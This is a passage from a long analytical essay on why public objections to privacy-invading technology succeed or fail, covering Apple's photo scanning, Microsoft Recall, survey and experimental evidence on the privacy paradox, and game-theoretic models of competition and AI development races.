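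The case for the plan was strong. In 2020 Facebook sent more than 20 million reports of abuse images to the American clearing house, and Apple sent 265. People don't store these images only on Facebook, so Apple was presumably missing a great many. Other companies scanned every photo on their servers, while Apple would have learned nothing about users below the threshold. The people in the images are also harmed again each time someone shares them, and they had no say in the debate.

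Critics mostly accepted the goal but objected to the list of fingerprints. A phone can't tell what a fingerprint depicts, so a government that forced Apple to add entries could search every iPhone for a banned cartoon or a protest leaflet. Apple said it would refuse such demands. More than 90 civil society groups asked it to drop the plan, thousands of people signed an open letter, and Apple employees complained internally. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting software from iPhones and found two different images with the same fingerprint. This alone would not have broken the scheme, because it had a second check, but it damaged confidence in Apple's assurances.

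No law prevented Apple from carrying out its photo-scanning plan, and few people were going to give up their iPhones over it. But objectors could threaten Apple's reputation, since it had been selling phones on privacy for years. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also announced optional encryption that would stop even Apple from reading iCloud photos. In 2023 its head of user privacy told a child-safety group that scanning could start "a slippery slope of unintended consequences", as critics had argued. Apple seems to have changed its mind, or at least its public argument, which companies in the other cases rarely did.

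Apple has not revived the plan, but the dispute continues. Abuse victims sued Apple in December 2024 for dropping the plan, and West Virginia sued in February 2026 over abuse material on iCloud. The critics' fear about governments proved reasonable when Britain secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted iCloud data. Apple withdrew the encryption option there in February 2025.

### Microsoft's Recall

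In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for a new line of Windows computers. It saves a picture of the screen every few seconds and makes the text and images searchable, so a user can find a recipe or contract they saw last month without remembering where. This would be useful to almost anyone, and all the data stays on the computer.

Before Microsoft launched Recall, security researchers found that it kept its record of the user's activity in an ordinary database, which any malicious program running under the user's account could copy. A thief who once had to wait for someone to type a password could now steal months of recorded activity at once. Microsoft also planned to turn Recall on by default. Britain's data protection regulator asked the company for an explanation.

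Microsoft needed good reviews for computers going on sale on 18 June, and the researchers had found fixable faults in Recall. Within three weeks Microsoft made Recall opt-in, encrypted its database and required a face, fingerprint or PIN to open it. It then pulled the feature from the launch. Microsoft released Recall in April 2025, off by default and removable.

These changes did little for people who send messages to someone using Recall. The messaging app Signal addressed this itself in May 2025 by having Windows treat its window like a copyrighted film, so that screenshots come out blank. By early 2026 journalists were reporting that Microsoft considered Recall a disappointment and was reconsidering it. The objection partly held, because Recall is available but stays off until the user turns it on.

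### What went with winning

The table compares these disputes with the earlier ones. "Visible" means people could see the harm as it happened. "Bystanders" means the practice affected people who had not signed up. "In wide use" refers to the disputed practice, since nearly all the products were already popular. "Law" means a specific law against the practice, with penalties, in at least one place. "Chokepoint" means a single actor could stop the practice at every company. "Alternative" means the objectors, or customers on their side, could take their business elsewhere.

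| Disputed practice | Outcome | Visible | Bystanders | In wide use | Law | Chokepoint | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographing strangers | Dissolved | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Strangers' faces in advertisements | Held | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Household data on disc (Lotus) | Delayed | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Facebook News Feed | Dissolved | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
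| Facebook Beacon | Partly held | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Public profile items, 2010 | Delayed | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| WhatsApp data sharing | Delayed | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Facebook face recognition | Partly held | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Background location tracking | Partly held | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sale of location data | Delayed | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
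| Smart speaker recordings | Delayed | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking by cookie | Delayed | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking across apps | Partly held | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Camera glasses | Delayed | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Apple photo scanning | Held | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft Recall | Partly held | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
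| Ring's link with Flock | Held | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ring Search Party | Delayed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Eight of the 18 objections held at least in part. Three of the four covered by a specific law did, compared with five of the other 14. The counts are the same when comparing objections with and without a chokepoint. The objection to cookies had both a law and a chokepoint but did not hold, because Europe enforced its law piecemeal and Google left cookies in Chrome.

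Objections held somewhat more often when the harm was visible (four of seven, against four of 11 for hidden harms) and when it affected bystanders (five of ten, against three of eight when it didn't). Wide use made almost no difference. Four of nine objections held whether or not people had an alternative. WhatsApp's objectors, for example, had rival apps to turn to, but this did little to help them.

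Laws and chokepoints account for only half the wins. Beacon, Apple's photo scanning, Recall and the Flock link involved neither. In all four, as with Kodak and the flour advertisements, the company could give way without hurting the product that made its money. How much a company would lose by giving way may well matter more than anything in the table. But outsiders can rarely measure that before the company decides, and it is easy to find a factor that fits the cases once their outcomes are known.

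The counts are even less reliable than their small size suggests. If the eight wins were scattered among the 18 rows at random, a given set of four rows would contain three or more of them about one time in five. Six of the rows involve Meta. Several rows could also be coded the other way. For example, advertisements that follow people around the web are arguably a visible harm, and recoding cookies on that basis would shrink the lead for visible harms to four wins in eight rows, against four in ten for the rest.

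The cases are also hand-picked from disputes that became famous. They leave out ideas that companies dropped because their lawyers or engineers objected internally, which makes resistance look weaker than it was. They leave out most of the practices that went ahead because hardly anyone noticed them, which makes resistance look stronger. Nobody knows which omission is more common.

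## Did people stop caring about privacy or give up?

Laws, chokepoints and companies' own interests help explain why companies gave way or carried on, but not why the public usually stopped protesting even when the practice continued. People may never have cared much about privacy, they may have given up on it, they may have got used to losing it, or each of them may have been stuck because everyone else stayed. Several explanations can be true of the same person, but they lead to different predictions about what people will do when somebody makes it easy to refuse.

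### Did people ever care?

In surveys people say they value privacy highly, but in experiments many of them hand over personal data for very little. Researchers have called this gap the privacy paradox since 2007. The simplest explanation is that people never cared much about privacy. It treats behaviour as better evidence than survey answers, because people can say they value privacy without giving anything up.

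The law professor Daniel Solove describes several of these experiments in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021). In one, researchers in Germany asked people to buy a DVD from one of two otherwise identical shops. One shop charged one euro less but asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked only for a year of birth and a favourite colour. Three-quarters of the participants said they had a very strong interest in data protection, and nearly everyone bought from the cheaper shop. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reports that buyers showed no preference between the shops even when the prices were equal. In a study of Gmail, which then scanned emails automatically, respondents rated the scanning 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness. Only about 35% would pay for a service that didn't scan, and the median amount they offered was $15 a year.

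*The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) reports the best-known experiment. In autumn 2014 a student club offered every undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $100 in Bitcoin, and 3,108 signed up. The sign-up form asked for friends' email addresses, and students who wanted to protect their friends could type in fake ones. Half of the students were asked again, this time with the offer of a free pizza to share with the friends they named. In this half, 5% gave only fake addresses without the pizza offer, and 2.5% did with it.

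Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) correctly said that an overwhelming majority of the students chose pizza, but about 95% had already given at least one real address for nothing. The pizza changed the behaviour of roughly one student in forty. The addresses were hardly secret, since the researchers checked them against MIT's online directory, but giving them revealed who the students' friends were. Those friends were going to get some of the pizza.

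Students who had rated privacy as important were no more protective of their friends than other students were. This is less damning than it sounds, because the rating questions asked how much students minded other people tracing their Bitcoin transactions. Someone could easily care about that and see no harm in naming three friends.

A less famous part of the study is better evidence for the paradox. Students chose one of four digital wallets, which the form listed in random order. Some wallets hid transactions from companies, and others hid them from the public or the government. When a wallet that hid transactions from companies came first, 28.6% of students picked one of that kind, and the share was 13 percentage points lower when none did. Students who had said they cared about this sort of privacy were just as easily swayed by the order, and a table explaining each wallet's strengths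 and weaknesses did little to reduce the effect.

However, a choice that depends on the order of a list is also poor evidence of how much anyone values the options. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that their results support two opposite conclusions. Small obstacles may push people away from what they want, in which case they need more protection. Or people may care only slightly about privacy, and say they care in surveys because answering requires no sacrifice. Athey told Stanford that firms with better privacy policies generally don't win more customers, which fits either reading. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, the version of the study published in 2026, concludes that giving people notice and a choice is unlikely to protect them.

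Solove rejects the privacy paradox. He argues that people in the experiments judge the risk of giving particular data to a particular recipient, whereas surveys ask about privacy in general. The DVD buyers told a shop their income, and strict European rules limited what the shop could do with it. Someone who would give a retailer their address for a dollar would not give it to a stalker at that price. Solove adds that legal protection may itself lower the price people ask for their data, because they have less to fear. If so, the low price is not a reason to remove the protection.

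This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a one-euro discount that people don't value privacy. But it also weakens the survey evidence. By the same reasoning, people's answers to a general question about privacy don't show what they would give up to protect it.

Cofone, who teaches law at Oxford, thinks people are mainly uncertain because they can't tell what a company will do with their data and so can't weigh the harm. To test this, he offered 357 Americans a choice between a $5 Starbucks voucher and a $7 one that required their name and favourite drink to appear on a promotional website. They could choose at once or wait a week and learn more about the website. Cofone reasoned that people who feared giving in to temptation would pay to commit early, while people who were uncertain would pay to wait.

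In the control group, where waiting was free, 22% waited. In another group, Cofone took a dollar off both vouchers for anyone who chose early, and 61% waited. He treats this as evidence that people like to keep their options open. But waiting also earned them an extra dollar and didn't delay the voucher, so people who cared only about money had a reason to wait too. It is fairer to compare the people who gave up a dollar. When waiting cost a dollar, 17 of 118 people paid to wait, and when choosing early cost a dollar, 12 of 120 paid to lock in the private voucher. That difference is too small to show which preference is more common.

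Cofone's control group is more useful for the simpler question of whether people care about privacy at all. A quarter of its members took the $5 voucher immediately, giving up $2 to keep information as trivial as their name and favourite drink off a website, while just over half took the $7 voucher.

### Wanting control and not expecting it

Digital resignation means wanting control over one's data but believing it is out of reach. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, call it a rational response to surveillance and argue that companies' routine practices encourage it. Using the term "privacy policy" may be one such practice. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper) reports that in a 2015 survey of 1,506 American internet users, 65% did not know that a website with a privacy policy may still share their data without permission.

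The researchers counted people as resigned if they agreed with two statements, placed among several others: that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and that they had come to accept having little. In 2015, 58% agreed with both (Penn Today's *Penn Study*). *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) reports that 74% did in a 2022 survey of 2,014 adults. Only 18% agreed that they didn't care what companies learned about them online. Facebook funded the survey with an unrestricted grant.

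Resignation may not have grown as much as these figures suggest. The 2015 survey was conducted by telephone and the 2022 one almost entirely online. The 2022 report also words the second statement two ways, once with "come to accept" and once with "come to believe", and it is easier to believe that one lacks control than to accept it. Pew Research Center surveys don't show a similar rise. In 2019, 81% of Americans felt they had little or no control over the data companies collected (Abril, 2019, in *Americans to Companies*), and by 2023 the share had fallen slightly, according to 9to5Mac (2023). A more recent Ipsos poll, *Everyone is concerned about data privacy*, put the share at 73%. Most Americans probably already felt this way by the late 2010s and still do.

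Resignation is so common that it does little to distinguish people who hand over their data from those who don't. Both of Turow's surveys asked people whether they would let their supermarket collect data about them in return for discounts. In 2015, 43% said yes, and 57% of those were resigned. But 58% of the whole sample was resigned, so resigned people were no more likely than anyone else to take the deal. In 2022, 47% said yes, and 81% of those were resigned. The researchers correctly concluded that someone who gives up data is far more likely to be resigned than to believe in the trade. But 74% of the whole sample was resigned, which implies that about 68% of the people who did not take the deal were resigned too.

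It does show that taking the discount is poor evidence of approval. It also creates a problem for Cofone's remedy, which is mainly to give people better information. In the 2015 survey, the people who knew most about marketers' practices were more likely to be resigned. In 2022, 84% of people with more than a bachelor's degree were resigned, against 70% of those with a high school education or less. Explaining data collection clearly may therefore leave people better informed but still resigned. Solove thinks their resignation would be justified, because nobody can keep track of what thousands of organisations do with their data.

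The surveys give clearer evidence that concern has not faded. In 2019, nearly 80% of Americans were concerned about how companies used their data, and in 2023, 81% were. In 2026, 61% told YouGov that limiting access to their data was very important, although a third said they took only moderate care of it.

Widespread use and concern about privacy also coexist with AI. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and 71% expect AI to make their personal information less secure. A quarter use chatbots to diagnose symptoms. Nearly all who get health information from chatbots find it at least somewhat helpful, but they are split on whether they are comfortable sharing personal health details with chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026).

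### Small steps and lower expectations

People may also have stopped objecting because surveillance came to seem normal. This can happen to one person through habituation, as it did with some readers of Android's permission lists. It can also happen between generations, without anyone changing their mind.

In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of researchers judged fish stocks against the numbers they had seen at the start of their careers. Each further fall looked modest, so they missed the size of the total decline. In *How Online Privacy Is Like Fishing*, published on Schneier on Security, Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier apply this "shifting baseline" to privacy. Their example is Microsoft's discovery that state-backed hackers were using its AI tools, which it could hardly have made without monitoring users. Some people objected to the word "spying",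 arguing that everybody expects a cloud company to watch its customers. Raghavan and Schneier take that expectation as a sign of how far the baseline has moved.

Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, in *Privacy Nicks*, explain how law could make this worse. A "nick" is a use of technology that exposes people a little more but carries little risk of immediate harm, while a "chop" does serious harm at once. They argue that American law mostly addresses chops. Judges look for a concrete harm, treat people as having consented if they clicked a button or went out in public, and consider each intrusion separately. Nicks therefore accumulate, and people get used to them. Since legal protection often depends on how much privacy people can reasonably expect, the law then permits more intrusion.

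When a doorbell camera films a visitor on a neighbour's path, it does no harm that a court would recognise, so nobody sues, and soon half the street has one. If the manufacturer then adds face recognition, a judge who asks what visitors expect will find that they already expect to be filmed. The new feature looks like a small step, although it would have been a large one on a street without cameras. Diamantis had much the same worry about contextual integrity, but Hartzog and colleagues apply it to privacy law generally. They want lawmakers to regulate the design of products and ban some practices outright, whatever people have come to expect.

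In her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, the business scholar Shoshana Zuboff treats companies as the driving force. She describes a four-stage cycle, with Google's Street View as her main example. A company takes data without asking (incursion) and keeps going while lawsuits and inquiries drag on, so that people get used to it (habituation). If it has to respond, it makes changes that satisfy critics for the moment (adaptation), then pursues the same data by a less contested route (redirection). Beacon fits the last two stages fairly well, because Facebook gave up the broadcasts but not the data behind them. Apple's photo scanning doesn't fit, because Apple dropped the plan and has not found another route.

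These accounts rest mostly on argument rather than measurement. Pauly could compare fish catches over decades, but Raghavan and Schneier offer no comparable data for privacy and rely on the analogy with fisheries. Hartzog and colleagues present a theory. In *Surveillance Normalization* (2023), Sundquist predicts that tracking people during the Covid-19 pandemic could lead them to accept surveillance for other purposes.

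The available evidence is mixed. Three of the Android interviewees had stopped reading permission lists, which is direct but very thin evidence of habituation. The Facebook users whom Stutzman and colleagues followed, by contrast, hid more from strangers each year until the company changed the site. In YouGov's figures, 74% of Americans over 65 prioritise data privacy, against 47% of those under 30. A shifting baseline would produce this gap, but so would people becoming more careful with age. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to ask 20-year-olds the same question in, say, 2006 and 2026.

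Courts haven't always reduced privacy protection as people came to expect less privacy, either. The law professor Orin Kerr argues instead that judges strengthen protection when new technology gives the police more power, a theory Hartzog and colleagues reject. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on phone location records fits Kerr's theory better, since it came after nearly everyone had carried a phone for years, though the police can still buy similar data.

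### Staying because others stay

A person can dislike a platform and still be worse off if they are the only one to leave it. Economists call this a collective trap, and Leonardo Bursztyn, of the University of Chicago, and three colleagues tested for it in an experiment with more than 1,000 college students. They first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The average was about $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists would normally treat these sums as the apps' value to their users and conclude that students were much better off with them.

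The researchers then asked students what they would pay if the others deactivated their accounts too. On average, students would pay about $28 to have everybody, including themselves, off TikTok, and about $10 for Instagram. About 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the app existed.

These answers are consistent. If a student's present position, on TikTok with everyone else, is worth $0, then leaving alone is worth minus $59 and leaving together is worth plus $28. The $87 difference is the loss from missing out while others stay. A student's continued use is therefore very weak evidence of whether they are glad that TikTok exists.

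The experiment shows that a large share of users can stay on a product that they would pay to abolish. Facebook's critics in 2018 and WhatsApp's in 2021 were in a similar position. But the experiment was not about privacy, and the students may have resented the time they wasted or the pressure to keep up. It also covered two apps for a month, and people might miss an app more, or less, after a year.

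The second trap is that other people can give away someone's data, even without network effects. The MIT students named their friends without asking them, and friends can tag a person who has never joined a site. Someone who refuses alone therefore protects only part of their information, and has less reason to refuse.

### The optimists' case

The last three explanations assume that people lost something worth keeping. Optimists about privacy point out that technology has also given people more of it. Before industrialisation, many families slept in one room, strangers were rare, and anyone with an embarrassing question had to ask somebody they knew. Today a teenager can read about contraception, or a believer about religious doubt, without anyone nearby finding out. Cars let people meet out of sight of their neighbours, and e-readers hide the covers of their books.

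Privacy from the people around us has generally grown, while privacy from companies and governments has shrunk. People often gain one by giving up the other. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom tells a company something they may be hiding from their family. Most of us would probably rather keep our neighbours out of our bedrooms than erase every file that institutions hold on us. Facebook's users made a similar choice when they hid their profiles from strangers while giving the company more information.

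Optimists can also point to fears that did not come true. Amateur photography did not make public life unbearable, and smart speakers don't normally send every conversation in the house to Amazon. But some fears failed to come true because people acted on them, as with Beacon and the flour advertisements. Others came true, mainly for a minority of people. Americans who worried in 2011 about a location file on their phones were not being absurd, since immigration officers can now buy phone location data. And people often don't have to trade one of the two kinds of privacy for the other. For example, a search engine could answer an embarrassing question without keeping a record of who asked.

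The optimists' case gives people a good reason to use these products, but it doesn't show that they accept everything the products do with their data.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Two offers would show whether people stopped caring about privacy or gave up: a simple, enforced way for an individual to refuse a practice without losing the product, and a rule that ends the practice, or closes the product, for everyone at once.

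| Explanation | Offered an easy refusal | Offered a rule for everybody | Cases it explains best |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never cared much | Few refuse | Few want it | Many smart speaker buyers |
| They gave up | Most refuse at once | Most want it | Background location, tracking across apps |
| They got used to it | Few refuse, mainly those who remember life before | Few want it | Photographing strangers, Facebook News Feed |
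| They were trapped by one another | Few refuse alone | Most want it | WhatsApp data sharing, staying on Facebook |

Apple has in effect given people the chance to refuse tracking twice, with its location reminders and its tracking prompt, and most people refused both times. This is strong evidence against the idea that people didn't mind hidden tracking or had got used to it. It fits resignation well, although some of those who refused had probably never known about the tracking and so couldn't have been resigned to it.

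But tapping a prompt, like answering a survey, takes almost no effort. The refusals show that most people would rather not be tracked, but not how much they would sacrifice to avoid it. Athey and colleagues' less flattering reading, that people have a real but slight taste for privacy, is therefore still possible. To rule it out, someone would have to ask people to give up more and more to refuse tracking and see when they stopped refusing. Cofone's vouchers provide one data point, where a quarter of people gave up two dollars to protect something trivial.

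The other cases need different explanations. Most of the Michigan smart speaker owners seem to have been indifferent rather than resigned. A shifting baseline fits News Feed, since newcomers soon outnumbered its critics, although some critics came to like it rather than just getting used to it. WhatsApp's objectors cared enough to download Signal but could not bring their friends with them.

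## Does competition weaken norms or protect them?

Rivals gave objectors some leverage in both the WhatsApp and Lotus disputes. WhatsApp users who objected could switch to Signal, and Lotus dropped its disc partly because its customers could buy another spreadsheet. But rivals are also the reason a newspaper can't afford to stop sharing its readers' identifiers, and AI developers have cited rivals when loosening their safety promises. Competition can apparently either weaken norms or protect them, so it would help to know what determines which.

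### Facebook while it had rivals

*The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (Srinivasan, 2019) makes the best case that competition protects privacy. Economists usually identify monopolies by their high prices, which doesn't work for a product that has always been free. Srinivasan, a former digital advertising executive, looks at quality instead, including privacy. She treats it as direct evidence of monopoly power when a company has to abandon an attempt to lower quality while it has rivals, then succeeds once they are gone.

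At the end of 2004 MySpace had 5 million members and Facebook had 1 million. Anyone could see a MySpace profile by default, and newspapers were soon blaming the site for sexual assaults and murders. Facebook required a university email address and by default showed profiles only to friends and others at the same university. It promised in its privacy policy that it "will not use cookies to collect private information" from anyone.

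Facebook first broke that promise with Beacon in November 2007. A New York Times reporter asked whether Facebook still received the details of a purchase when the buyer declined to publish it. Chamath Palihapitiya, a Facebook vice president, replied, "Absolutely not." Within hours, the security researcher Stefan Berteau examined the traffic and found that Facebook did receive them, even from people who had logged out. Facebook confirmed this within days. In 2009, while the embarrassment over Beacon was still recent, Facebook promised members a vote on future changes to its privacy policy.

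Facebook launched the Like button in April 2010. To add the button, a website puts a line of Facebook's code on its pages. The code lets Facebook see who is reading which page, as an advertising company's code does, whether or not the visitor clicks. More than 50,000 sites added Facebook's buttons and similar tools in the first week. Late that year the Dutch researcher Arnold Roosendaal showed that the button was also tracking people who had never joined Facebook, and the company called this a bug. In September 2011 another researcher found that logging out didn't stop the tracking. Facebook's staff replied, as they had before, that the company did not use this information to target advertisements.

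In late 2012 Facebook, by then a public company with more than a billion members, proposed to abolish member votes. Of those who voted on the proposal, 88% were against it, but the result was binding only if 30% of members, about 300 million people, took part. Fewer than a million did. In June 2014 Facebook announced that it would use people's browsing on other sites to target ads. By then MySpace was no longer a serious rival, Google was closing its social network Orkut, and Facebook's code was on roughly 30% of the million most-visited websites.

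The order of events fits Srinivasan's account well. But this is the history of one company, and much besides its rivals changed between 2007 and 2014. Facebook gained shareholders who expected growth, its members moved to smartphones, and other advertising companies made tracking across websites routine. Her list of departed rivals also includes hi5 and BlackPlanet, which she notes elsewhere were still running, and leaves out Google+, which Google did not close until 2019. These problems weaken her account less than they might seem to, because a social network puts little pressure on Facebook if few people's friends use it.

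The more serious difficulty is that, on Srinivasan's own evidence, Facebook was already receiving people's browsing data in 2007 and again from 2010, when it still had rivals. It waited until 2014 to use the data openly for advertising. Members could compare MySpace's default settings with Facebook's, but they couldn't compare how the two handled cookies unless somebody like Berteau inspected the traffic. The narrower claim that competition protected the privacy members could see seems more convincing than Srinivasan's.

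### Was Facebook a monopoly?

Srinivasan's argument also depends on Facebook having had monopoly power. Marchese, who has also written for the technology trade group NetChoice, denies this in *Debunking the "Big is Bad" Bogeyman*. He is answering a different proposal for an antitrust case, by Fiona Scott Morton and David Dinielli, but his objections apply to Srinivasan's argument too. He notes that younger Americans were leaving Facebook for its competitors, and that a newspaper columnist asked in 2007 whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly, shortly before it did. The MySpace example is a good reason not to treat any lead as permanent, but it doesn't weaken Srinivasan's argument much, because MySpace lost to a rival that offered more privacy, which is how she thinks competition should work.

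In December 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook, now called Meta, for illegally keeping a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

His reasons are in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at friends' posts. They spend most of the rest watching short videos by strangers, which TikTok and YouTube also offer. If the market includes those two companies, Meta has about 30% of the time people spend in it. If YouTube is excluded, Meta's share is 54%, according to the FTC's own expert, and American courts have rarely found a monopoly below about 65%.

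Boasberg's ruling weakens Srinivasan's argument less than the result suggests. The FTC could get an injunction only against a present or imminent violation, so he did not decide whether Meta had a monopoly in 2012 or 2014, the period her argument depends on. The FTC did make an argument rather like hers, that Meta had let its free apps get worse. It pointed to more advertisements, falling scores in user surveys and fewer posts from friends, but not to tracking on other websites. Boasberg rejected all three points. Users whom Facebook showed no advertisements spent only 7% more time on it, and in Europe fewer than one user in 10,000 pays for a version without them. But he allowed that the apps might be "still worse than they would be if Meta faced more competition", which is hard to prove directly because nobody can observe what the apps would be like under that competition.

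The FTC said in January 2026 that it would appeal (Bloomberg Law, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026) and was still pressing the appeal in October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). In a case closer to Srinivasan's theory, users say that a monopoly let Facebook take their personal data without paying for it. They too are trying to revive their suit (MediaPost, *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims*, 2026).

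If Boasberg is right and TikTok has been a fierce competitor since it reached the United States in 2018, Srinivasan's theory predicts that Meta should have had to restore some of the privacy it took away in 2014. There is little sign of this, and Meta began using people's AI chats to choose their advertisements only a month after the ruling. Srinivasan could fairly reply that TikTok doesn't replace a network of friends and doesn't offer more privacy. But that would mean rivals protect privacy only if they compete on it.

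### When the advertiser is the customer

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* argues that rivals may even compete to provide less privacy, and calls such competition "toxic". Advertisers pay more to reach people they recognise, so a publisher that refuses to track its readers while its competitors continue to do so earns about 70% less advertising revenue, according to an estimate from Britain's competition authority. New rivals with the same business model therefore add to the number of companies collecting data.

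The 70% is what a publisher loses if it alone refuses tracking. If all publishers refused together, advertisers would still want to reach readers and would have to buy untargeted space, so each publisher would presumably lose much less. The figure therefore doesn't show what tracking is worth to publishers as a group.

The article's market figures also don't show that more competition made privacy worse. Google, Meta and Amazon's share of advertising spending outside China rose from 33.8% in 2019 to 51.9% in 2023, so the market was becoming more concentrated while tracking flourished, and Srinivasan could cite the same numbers for her argument. The case for toxic competition rests on incentives, which are fairly clear, but comparing similar markets with more and fewer competitors would strengthen it.

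The two arguments are compatible, because a social network competes for both users and advertisers. Competition for users rewards privacy that users notice. Srinivasan's example is Snapchat, which also lives on advertising but attracted users with disappearing messages. Competition for advertisers rewards tracking, which users mostly don't notice. Facebook faced both pressures in 2007, but by 2014 only the pressure from users had weakened.

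The Institute for New Economic Thinking article proposes changing what companies compete for. The law would ban manipulative design and make privacy the default, much as Apple's tracking prompt did for iPhone apps, so that respecting users would no longer put companies at a disadvantage.

### Two firms and a safeguard

In a hypothetical example, two firms split a market worth 100 equally. Each spends 10 of its 50 in sales on a safeguard and keeps 40.

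A firm that drops the safeguard saves the 10 it costs. If its rival keeps the safeguard, the firm also takes 20 of the rival's sales, perhaps because its product comes out sooner or earns more from advertisers. But each firm that drops the safeguard costs both firms 8 each in expected harm, such as lawsuits and lost trust in the whole industry. A firm that drops it alone ends up with 50 + 20 − 8 = 62, and its rival with 50 − 20 − 10 − 8 = 12. If both drop it, no sales move, and each ends up with 50 − 8 − 8 = 34.

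The last column changes one thing. Customers now value the safeguard, so the 20 in sales moves to the firm that keeps it.

| What the firms do | Payoffs if dropping it wins sales | Payoffs if keeping it wins sales |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep it | 40 each | 40 each |
| One drops it | 62 for the dropper, 12 for the keeper | 22 for the dropper, 52 for the keeper |
| Both drop it | 34 each | 34 each |

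When dropping the safeguard wins sales, a firm gains 22 by dropping it, whatever its rival does: it ends up with 62 instead of 40 if the rival keeps the safeguard, and 34 instead of 12 if the rival drops it. The 22 is the 10 saved plus the 20 gained in sales, minus the 8 of harm the firm does to itself. The firm ignores the 8 of harm it does to its rival. Both firms therefore drop the safeguard and end up with 34 each, although each would have had 40 if both had kept it.

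A penalty above 22 gives each firm a reason to keep the safeguard whatever its rival does. If a regulator charges 25 for dropping it, a firm that drops it alone gets 37 instead of 40, and a firm that drops it when its rival does gets 9 instead of 12. With a penalty of 20, both firms still drop the safeguard and end up with 14 each, which is worse for them than no penalty. Fines and settlements that companies can treat as a running cost, like the ones over smart speaker recordings, have the same defect.

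No penalty is needed when customers favour the safeguard by the same 20. A firm that drops it then loses 18 overall, because it saves 10 but loses 20 in sales and suffers 8 of harm from its own decision. If customers are indifferent, the firm gains only 2 by dropping the safeguard, so a small penalty is enough. Since the number of competitors is the same in every case, whether competition destroys the safeguard or enforces it depends on which way customers move.

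If one company owns both firms, it makes 100 − 20 = 80 with the safeguard on both products and 100 − 32 = 68 without it, because it bears all the harm that the two firms used to inflict on each other. It therefore keeps the safeguard. But if the harm falls on users who have nowhere else to go, the monopolist makes 100 without the safeguard and 80 with it, so it drops the safeguard. Monopoly is therefore safer than competition when carelessness hurts the whole industry, but more dangerous when it hurts captive customers. This is probably why Facebook's history and the theory of AI races seem to support opposite conclusions about competition.

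Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes a similar distinction for accidents. Customers can punish a company whose product hurts them, so the market adds to the legal pressure to take care. Market pressure is much weaker for a catastrophe that mostly hurts people who never bought the product. Legal pressure is weaker too, because a company can't pay damages worth more than it owns. In the paper's example, a firm with assets of 15 has little reason to fear a penalty of 25. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and so has an interest in recommending compulsory insurance for AI developers, but the point about customers doesn't depend on that recommendation.

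Two firms that compete year after year may be able to keep the safeguard without pressure from customers or regulators. Suppose each keeps it until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A firm that drops it first gains 22 this year and loses 6 in every later year, so it will keep the safeguard if it values next year's money at more than about 79% of this year's. A voluntary commitment between rivals could therefore survive if each could see what the other was doing and expected the competition to continue. It would not survive if one year's winner could take the market permanently.

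### Models of AI races

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman made that assumption in *Racing to the Precipice*, an early model of an AI race circulated in 2013 and published in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each can go faster by giving up safety, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. The danger can rise with the number of teams and with how much each team minds another one winning, which the paper calls enmity. Surprisingly, it can also rise when teams know more about one another's capabilities, probably because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows what it would gain by cutting corners.

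*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models such a race numerically. Three labs start with AI that automates machine learning engineering and race to build AI that beats human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Labs that arrive earlier have better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. Each lab therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only part of the danger it creates, like the firm that ignores the 8 in harm it does to its rival.

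The racing labs use half their computing power for research and finish in 18 months, with a 75.0% chance of catastrophe. If a rule makes every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, but they keep racing, the chance falls to 53.6%. If a rule limits every lab's research to the share that would be best for the three together, they finish in 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. A single lab that adopts the slower pace achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan also concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race.

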